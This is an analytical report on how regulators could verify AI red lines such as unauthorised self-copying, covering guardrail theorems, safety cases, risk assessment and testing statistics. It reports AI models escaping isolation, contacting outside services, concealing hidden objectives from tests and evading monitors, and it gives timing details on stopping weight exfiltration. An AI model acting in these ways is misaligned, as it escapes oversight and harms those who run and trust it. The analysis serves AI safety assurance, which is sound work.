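The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any action the system considers. For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) and a prior weight of one in a thousand, α must be below one in 100,000. A developer doesn't know which theory is true, and so has to guess its prior weight. If the developer's set of theories doesn't include the true one, the theorem gives no bound.

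Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns for each guardrail, with 1,024 equally weighted theories about how the arms pay. For 99% confidence, the theorem again requires an α of roughly one in 100,000. When α was close enough to zero to make the guarantee meaningful, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the player died often. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as taking the plain average of all the theories, which comes with no such guarantee.

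The paper closes with six open problems, including overcaution, the amount of computation needed to find the weights, the specification of harm in ordinary language, and the effect of approximation errors. The kind of guarantee the method can offer depends on those errors. The theorem assumes exact weights and would give a bound that holds with a stated confidence. In practice, a neural network would estimate the weights, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Until someone can limit those mistakes, the method offers something closer to an estimate that improves with computation.

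Bengio's more recent work concerns a different probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Other software could use it as a guardrail that blocks an action if the predicted risk of harm is too far above the risk of doing nothing.

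Training might produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that systematically underestimates harm. The main theorem, in a version dated July 2026, limits the probability of this to C × R. Suppose all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

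Those figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but argue less formally that C and R are small. They expect R to be tiny because a random predictor is very unlikely to make the many coordinated errors, across many questions, that serious harm would require, and C to be modest because nothing in the training signal favours such errors. Both arguments are plausible, but a regulator who wanted a number would still need someone to establish values for C and R in a real training run.

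The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, malicious prompts, or the safety of agents built around the predictor, all of which a red line would have to address. The 2026 paper specifies what the process for labelling the training data must achieve, but it does not give a finished algorithm. A developer could therefore use the result as one part of an argument that an agent will not copy itself, but would need other evidence about the agent.

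### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Dalrymple launched it and was its first director. He originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In April 2025, nine British teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, received funding to develop quantitative guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

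ARIA dropped much of this plan within a year. It first cut a strand of machine-learning research that would have trained specialised AI systems to build world models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He thought he would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this strand into a toolkit for writing and checking proofs.

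ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications to physical systems, although the first-round projects continue to their planned end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA now regards that hypothesis as false because companies did make such models openly available.

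Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with computer security. Ammann keeps the idea of a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and wants developers to certify the behaviour of all three together.

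ARIA made these changes because AI advanced quickly and political agreement did not follow, not because anyone discovered that sound bounds are impossible. But the changes matter to anyone who wants to make such a bound a legal requirement soon, because the programme best placed to show a powerful general-purpose system working behind a verified gatekeeper has made that goal a much lower priority and is due to end in 2027.

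Its output so far consists mostly of mathematics, software tools and models of particular industries. Teams are designing languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and certificates. Some teams have finished, but others, including a University of Birmingham group that studies supermartingale certificates, were still working when ARIA last updated *Funded projects*. The company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains.

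The newest projects apply proof to ordinary software. When ARIA invited proposals, Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) described a series of eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the results of each. Ammann acknowledged that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects, with targets ranging from the code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents.

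Containment is directly relevant to the copying rule. If engineers could prove that the software around an agent never lets it open an unauthorised connection, the proof would hold whatever the agent tried, and nobody would need to understand the model inside. The proof would not cover a hardware flaw or an employee whom the agent had persuaded to take the file out.

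## The case for a reasoned safety case with measured risk

Even a proof about an agent's software leaves gaps, so supporters of safety cases want a regulator to judge the developer's whole argument, including any proofs, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Advocates of safety cases point out that regulators approve aircraft, reactors and medicines without demanding proof. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) accepts that provable assurances would be the most dependable kind for advanced AI. It argues that where no proof is available, evidence and reasoning can still establish other levels of assurance, depending on their quality. Buhl and colleagues consider a system safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, so the developer has to state how much risk remains.

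*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a weakness in the comparison with other industries. Safety cases for aircraft and reactors rely on precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. AI developers train a model first and then find out what it can do. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model after the company has finished its safety case. The record of other industries is therefore a good reason to use safety cases, but it does not show that AI developers can supply evidence of the same quality.

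### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Most proposals build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot obtain its own weights file". Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test.

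The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to neglect. Suppose testers asked a model 200 times to steal its own weights and it failed every time. These failures support the safety claim only if the testers gave the model tools as good as those it will have in service and tried as hard as a determined attacker would to bring out its abilities. A developer who reports the failures without addressing these conditions has left out the argument.

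Lee and colleagues sort arguments into several types, some of which suit red lines better than others. A comparative argument holds that a system is no worse than an existing one. This may be reasonable for software that ranks bids for a government contract, where officials already make mistakes. But a red line needs an argument about absolute risk, because showing that a model is no more likely to copy itself than last year's model isn't reassuring if last year's model could also copy itself.

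A reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt the case, which safety engineers call defeaters. The tests may have contained a bug or been easier than the real task. A claim can also be true but too narrow. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that developers may define a convenient setting that leaves out part of the real one. For example, a safety case for a public chat service would not cover the same model working inside the company with access to the company's source code. For each doubt, the developer has to find better evidence, change the system, or add the doubt to the stated residual risk. Lee and colleagues would have a government body or an accredited third party do the checking, and would keep approved versions in a registry so auditors can trace changes.

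### A safety case against unauthorised copying

Suppose a developer wants to run a software-writing agent on its own servers for a year. The regulator will allow at most a one in 1,000 chance that the agent puts an unauthorised working copy of itself on an outside machine during that time. The limit and the ranges below are invented, but in an actual safety case each number would have a source.

The simplest safety case would be that the model lacks the skill to escape. GPT-5.4's successes in Air and colleagues' laboratory make that claim hard to defend for the strongest current models. A well-defended server would probably be harder to escape from than their test machines, but a cautious developer would still assume that, without safeguards, between 10% and 100% of the model's attempts would succeed.

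The developer also has to estimate how often the agent will try. Logs of monitored use are the natural source, but they contain only the attempts that somebody recognised.

To test the network controls, the developer would hire a red team, people who attack the safeguards on purpose, and give them AI models to help. A formal proof might cover part of the filtering software, and the red team would then look for ways around that part.

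Monitoring works only if people can stop the copy in time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the times for an incident at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

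The delay in September would have been too long to stop some copying attempts. A one-terabyte weights file takes about two hours and 13 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, and 22 hours at a tenth of that speed. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but most of that delay came before anyone stopped the work. A cap on outgoing traffic would give staff more time to decide, and the developer could measure the effect in drills.

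| Quantity | Source of the number | Invented range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Logs of monitored use | 1 to 10 |
| Chance that an attempt would succeed without safeguards | Tests in which researchers tell the model to copy itself | 0.1 to 1 |
| Chance that the network controls fail to block it | Red-team attacks, with proof for part of the software | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Chance that staff detect or stop it too late | Timed drills and past incidents | 0.01 to 0.1 |

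Multiplying the lowest values gives a yearly risk of one in a million, and multiplying the highest gives one in 100. These results differ by a factor of 10,000 because each of the four quantities is uncertain by a factor of ten. All four are unlikely to lie at the same extreme unless something pushes them in the same direction. If they vary independently, and every value within a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the risk has a 95% chance of lying between about one in 130,000 and one in 760.

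The middle of the range is one in 10,000, well within the limit, but the upper end exceeds it. The regulator therefore needs a rule about which figure counts. If it uses the upper end, the developer has to lower that figure. If a traffic cap brought the chance of stopping a copy too late down to between 0.001 and 0.01, even the worst combination would fall to one in 1,000.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability accounts for what has already gone wrong. A model that can get past the network controls is probably also better than average at avoiding the monitor. The last row should therefore describe only attempts that have already got past the network controls, which are the rarest and the hardest to study.

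### Probabilistic risk assessment without a failure record

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why PRA does not transfer directly from an electricity grid to AI. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates. The system may also develop new ways to fail while running, and a new version may have abilities with no historical record.

They change the method in three ways, starting with the search for hazards. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they suppose that it is as strong as it could be while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm could follow. For the copying rule, they might first imagine a brilliant hacker with today's network access, and then a model with today's skills and unrestricted access, which could reveal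 different escape routes.

Assessors then trace each route to its effects on society. An unauthorised copy does little damage while it sits on a server, so they ask what it might do next, who might use it and how quickly the harm could spread. A regulator would need the same information to set a limit for copying.

Finally, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering an order of magnitude. They compare each scenario with reference examples and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card with an overall level of risk.

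These bands summarise structured judgement, not measured frequencies, but they let a reviewer see which assumption most affects the result and change that assumption. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits a search for neglected dangers, but a regulator enforcing a red line has already chosen the question and will often need more depth than the method provides.

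### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published several assessments that resemble safety cases, starting with a pilot in 2025. In February 2026 it issued the first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The report covers both the models' capabilities and their safeguards.

Anthropic states its risk ratings in words. In a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it rated the overall risk "Very low but not negligible". In a later assessment, it again rated the risk very low, but higher than before. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment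 means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The August report comes close to a PRA in form. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, one of which is a model copying its weights out and running on its own. It writes the expected harm as a sum over several kinds of misalignment, and breaks the terms into factors such as how likely that misalignment is and how likely staff are to prevent the harm. But it fills in the formula mostly with judgements such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied.

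A regulator cannot compare "very low" with a limit of one in 1,000 a year, because one reader may take the phrase to mean one in 100 and another one in a million. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a precise number would overstate what it knows. The bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose largely meet that concern, because a range such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000" is openly imprecise but still usable by a regulator.

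OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI describes its own work as a step towards that goal, which it calls an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

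OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the safeguards such a case would rely on. The company trains models to behave as intended, restricts what they can access, blocks dangerous requests or actions, and monitors what they do. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm. When employees start using a model for real work, the model can access the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on its training and on monitoring. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

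This is much of the material for a safety case, including reasons for using different safeguards at different stages. But the performance figures that 日本時事新聞 reports from OpenAI, such as the 35-second stop, are response times, not probabilities that the safeguards will fail.

### How confident to be in the argument

A risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of one in 10,000. A reviewer is 95% confident in the argument, and thinks the risk could be as high as one in ten if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 200, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. For the total to fall to one in 1,000, the reviewer would have to be just over 99% confident.

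Those confidence figures are very hard to justify. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days with a forecast 95% chance of rain, but reviewers of AI safety cases have no comparable record. They may also never learn that an argument was wrong, because a system can avoid disaster for years by luck.

The strength of a safety case also depends on how its claims are combined. Wisakanto and colleagues object that one false claim can invalidate a whole case. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are. A case is much stronger when any one of several safeguards would be enough. If there are three independent safeguards and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. Developers use layers of protection for this reason, but a more capable model may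 weaken every layer at once.

A proven bound depends on a world model that is as uncertain as the argument in a safety case, so uncertainty about the argument is not a reason to prefer the bound. Under either approach, a regulator can reduce the problem by requiring the conclusion to hold even if any single claim is false. For the copying rule, the developer might have to show that the risk stays within the limit even if the monitor fails completely.

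### Developers who grade themselves

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in concluding that it can release the model. The best public example of an outside check is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The review examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

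Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been consistent with any probability from zero to just under 50%.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, fifteen of the sixteen had put the chance below 50%, and one had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result. It recommended a larger survey, more neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

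METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. But it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

This episode shows that outside review can work but depends heavily on the developer. METR saw unpublished material and criticised the report in public, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, a power METR wants to remove from future reviews. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement,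 but reviewers would be more independent if a regulator appointed them and the developer could not block their findings.

Reviewers also need to check that the safeguards described in a safety case are the ones in use. The Next Web reported Anthropic's disclosure that for eleven months it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Any safety case that relied on those filters for the contractors' work would have been wrong throughout that period, however well argued.

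### What behaviour cannot reveal

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever anyone is testing produces the same test results as a model without one, so those results cannot show which model the developer has. Seth and Sankarapu accept tests as evidence that a model has an ability, or that its bias stays within certain bounds, but not as proof that hidden objectives or deception are absent.

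This objection applies to Anthropic's August report. Many of its claims depend on the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Finding no signs of severe misalignment is reassuring only if that premise is true.

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other documents to see whether independent reviewers could check the claims each seems to require. For each document, they compared the model access assumed by the evidence it accepts with the access outside evaluators routinely get. They rated three red, meaning evaluators currently lack the necessary access at scale. Sixteen were amber, meaning special access arrangements could partly close the gap. Only Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme was rated partly green, because most of its claims concern things ordinary tests can measure.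 A United Nations resolution received no rating.

The inventory is weaker evidence than the argument about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they had to infer what some of the texts assume. For example, they rated California's SB 53 red because they read its requirement to report on catastrophic risk as implying that developers can establish the absence of hidden objectives. They acknowledge that a developer can comply with the law without doing so, and a critic could reasonably say that the law asks for less than they suppose.

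They propose that laws state plainly what behavioural tests can establish and set a different standard of evidence for claims that a hidden property is absent. They also propose giving outside evaluators, who already test some models before release under voluntary agreements, evidence about what happens inside the models.

One proposed pilot combines three kinds of internal evidence. The first comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests for a concept in the model's internal activity. The second comes from activation patching, which replaces part of that activity to find which components cause a behaviour. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would repeat the analysis on secure hardware, with thresholds fixed in advance and limited computing time, and would publish the result even if the analysis failed.

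Such evidence could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe this accurate would be a useful monitor, but far from a guarantee. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. A developer might also, deliberately or not, train a model so that the probe classifies its deceptive responses as honest.

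The pilot tests claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to give detailed help with a biological weapon. It would not settle the much broader question that prompted it, whether a model has *no* hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu think the full set of methods is not yet practical for the largest models, and they accept that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is too immature to supply the missing evidence on its own. If the pilot fails, they think governments should narrow the claims that developers must substantiate.

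Defenders of safety cases can persuasively reply that, for some red lines, a developer can assume the model will try to escape and argue that the safeguards would stop it. Researchers call this a control safety case. Seth and Sankarapu consider it compatible with their proposal because it limits the risk whatever the model's objectives, as long as the safeguards hold. The copying rule forbids an outcome, so the regulator may not need to know those objectives.

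With this reply, the safety case depends on safeguards that can withstand a capable opponent. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the company's isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. A control safety case for such a model would need strong evidence that monitoring and shutdown still work after isolation fails.

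## What testing can establish about rare failures

Test results are the easiest kind of evidence for developers to produce, and most safety cases depend on them somewhere. Enough tests without a violation can show that violations are uncommon, but no feasible number can show directly that they are as rare as Russell's limits require. Test results are also misleading when the system behaves differently in real use.

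### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system crosses a red line with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A developer who sees no violations in 3,000 tests can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000. If one violation occurs, the developer needs about 4,700 tests to make the same claim.

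"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in a test of this length. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before testing.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, that the system does not change afterwards, and that testers notice every violation. If an automated grader misses half of all violations at random, the developer needs twice as many tests. Running more tests will not uncover a kind of violation that the grader always misses.

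### From a yearly limit to a limit per use

Russell's limit on the risk of human extinction is about one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) a year. To compare this with test results, a regulator has to convert it into a limit for each use. Suppose people and companies use AI systems a trillion (10¹²) times a year, or about 2.7 billion times a day. That order of magnitude is plausible, because *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. If every use carries the same risk, the limit per use is 10⁻⁸ divided by 10¹², or 10⁻²⁰. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3 × 10²⁰ tests without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 9,500 years.

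To show a risk below 10⁻⁸ a year by experience alone, the systems would have to run at their normal rate for 300 million years without a catastrophe, however many uses that involved.

A developer could fairly object that most uses give a model no opportunity to do anything catastrophic. If only one use in a million did, the developer could test only those uses, and each could carry a risk of 10⁻¹⁴. That would still require 3 × 10¹⁴ tests. The developer could also point out that most violations of a red line would not cause extinction. If one violation in 10,000 did, the limit for violations would be 10,000 times looser, and both adjustments together would reduce the number of tests to 30 billion. But the developer would need evidence for both fractions, which tests of the model cannot supply.

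The table compares Russell's limit with two milder ones. Apart from Russell's yearly figure, the numbers are invented.

| Red line | Limit | Uses a year | Limit per use | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing human extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 trillion | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Unauthorised copying by one company's agent | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 million tasks | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
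| Posing as a human when sincerely asked | 1 in 1,000 conversations | Any number | 10⁻³ | About 3,000 |

Three billion agent tasks would cost three billion dollars at a dollar each, so even the middle case is too expensive for most developers. The last case is easy to test, because a developer could run 3,000 conversations in an afternoon, and could run three million if the regulator wanted a limit of one in a million. One deception of this kind usually does little harm, so a regulator could set a limit that tests can check. The limit still has to account for scale, because a rate of one in 1,000 over a billion such conversations would mean a million deceptions.

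### What a clean set of prompts is worth

Public safety tests are much smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, calculates what conclusions they can support. Kaur calls the mathematics "elementary", and readers can check it with a calculator. Kaur traces the underlying bound to a 1983 medical journal article.

AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that type is below 0.57%. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, testers need 299 prompts. If the rate is 0.1%, they need 2,995, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has only 2,100. A model with a rate of 0.1% would get through AdvBench without giving a harmful answer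 59% of the time.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. The reviewer compares two possibilities, that the model has an unacceptable rate of harm, p₁, or a lower and acceptable rate, p₀. After n clean tests, the odds that the rate is unacceptable are multiplied by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Suppose the reviewer initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, Λ is about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. The same clean result is therefore much weaker evidence about a rare failure than about a common one.

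For any maximum number of tests, there is a threshold below which an unacceptable failure rate is too low for testing to give much evidence against it. Below that threshold, finding no failures can't even halve the odds that the system has the unacceptable rate rather than the acceptable one. Kaur puts the threshold at about 1.4 in 100,000 for 100,000 prompts and an acceptable rate half the unacceptable one. The maximum of 100,000 is an assumption, and a large developer could run far more. But the threshold falls only in proportion to the number of tests, so a billion prompts would lower it to about 1.4 in a billion, still about a hundred billion times higher than 10⁻²⁰.

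One of Kaur's comparisons is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the unacceptable rate. When that rate is 1%, a clean set of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a set with one harmful answer. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single harmful answer still counts in favour of the safer model. When the unacceptable rate is one in 100,000, one harmful answer carries more than 260 times as much evidence as a clean set. A confirmed violation also proves that the system can cross the line, a possibility that no number of clean tests can rule out.

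### Prompts that resemble one another

Test writers often produce many variants of the same request. If a model refuses one, it will probably refuse the rest, so the other variants add less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same request.

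With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If AdvBench had this structure, its 520 prompts would provide as much evidence as about 153 independent ones, and a test with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur presents the correction as an approximation, but similar prompts always make it more likely that a test finds no failures by luck.

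Developers do not always publish enough to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave an answer worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers for each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many individual answers were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate of harmful answers, which would be more useful than the rate per prompt because users receive individual answers.

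### Testers who adapt

A skilled red team adapts its attacks to the model's responses, and its failure to break a model can be much stronger evidence of safety than a fixed list of prompts that produces no violations. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by comparing how often a testing campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a violation to have the same effect, if unsafe models violate the red line on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%.

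The difference between the two success rates matters more than the success rate against unsafe models. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, five failures in a row are weaker evidence that a model is safe than one failure by the first campaign. To learn the rates, testers have to try the campaign on models already known to be unsafe and on others known to be acceptable. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and suitable models for the comparison would be hard to find, especially acceptable ones.

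Kaur warns that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To run a second trial, the developer needs a new team that starts from scratch. But two teams with the same training may overlook the same weakness, so the second team's failure to find it would add little evidence that it is absent.

Adaptive testing can give a regulator good reason to believe that people with a certain level of skill, time and access cannot break a system, which is valuable in a safety case. It does not establish a failure probability such as 10⁻²⁰ per use, because nobody could measure an attack campaign's success rates precisely enough.

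### How much evidence to demand

A regulator has to decide how small Λ must be before a developer may release the system. Kaur derives the threshold from the loss ratio, L, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. If O is the initial odds that the model is unsafe, release is justified when Λ is at most

1 / (L × O)

If a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the initial odds are even, Λ must be 0.01 or less. To rule out a 1% failure rate to this standard, a developer would need 915 clean prompts. Ruling out a 0.1% rate would take 9,204, and a 0.01% rate would take 92,097.

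The number of prompts depends on the logarithm of L, so it would only triple if a wrong release were a million times as bad as a delay. The failure rate that the regulator needs to rule out matters much more, since making it ten times lower requires about ten times as many prompts. A catastrophic red line is therefore hard to test mainly because its acceptable failure rate is so low.

### Software that must almost never fail

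Aircraft engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when some equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years.

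They then examined whether developers could save time by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating from the improvement. As programmers removed bugs from one experimental program, its failure rate fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over six measurements. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation limit. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

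Redundancy raises a similar difficulty. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts and fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion. A developer can test each safeguard separately with a few thousand attempts, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that tests cannot establish independence at such low rates. Confirming the combined rate by experiment would take billions of attempts. A safety case for the copying rule has this problem if it multiplies the failure rates of a filter, a monitor and a shutdown procedure.

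As an exception, Butler and Finelli found that enough testing may be feasible for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their aviation limit falls to 16 days. This might help with an AI system that makes one important decision a month, if testers can reproduce the circumstances of those decisions. It does not help with a popular general-purpose model, because a trillion uses a year is more than 30,000 a second.

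In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion after considering testing together with other evidence, such as good engineering practice. The combined evidence supported stronger claims than testing alone, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. They suggested that society might decide not to deploy some systems, or might openly accept a weaker requirement.

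*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the question and found the original message still valid. It also rejected the reading that the original work had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. With enough simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure. The second doubt is serious for AI, because another AI model often judges the results.

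In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepted that this will probably not be practical in every case. His argument is compatible with the earlier results, which concern extremely demanding limits and do not prevent a developer from measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000.

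### What engineers know before testing

The rule of three does not account for how a system was built. A simple emergency brake with a well-understood design deserves more trust than an opaque system with the same clean test record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how an assessor can include knowledge of a system's design without being overoptimistic.

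Zhao and colleagues use driverless cars as their example. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. Suppose engineers are already 90% confident, from the design and from tests of the car's backup systems, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues then make the most pessimistic assumption compatible with that belief, that in the remaining 10% of cases the car is only just less safe than a human driver.

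The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. Raising the odds by that factor of about 2.1 takes 69 million clean miles. If the engineers were initially 10% confident, the car would need 476 million, more than the rule of three requires.

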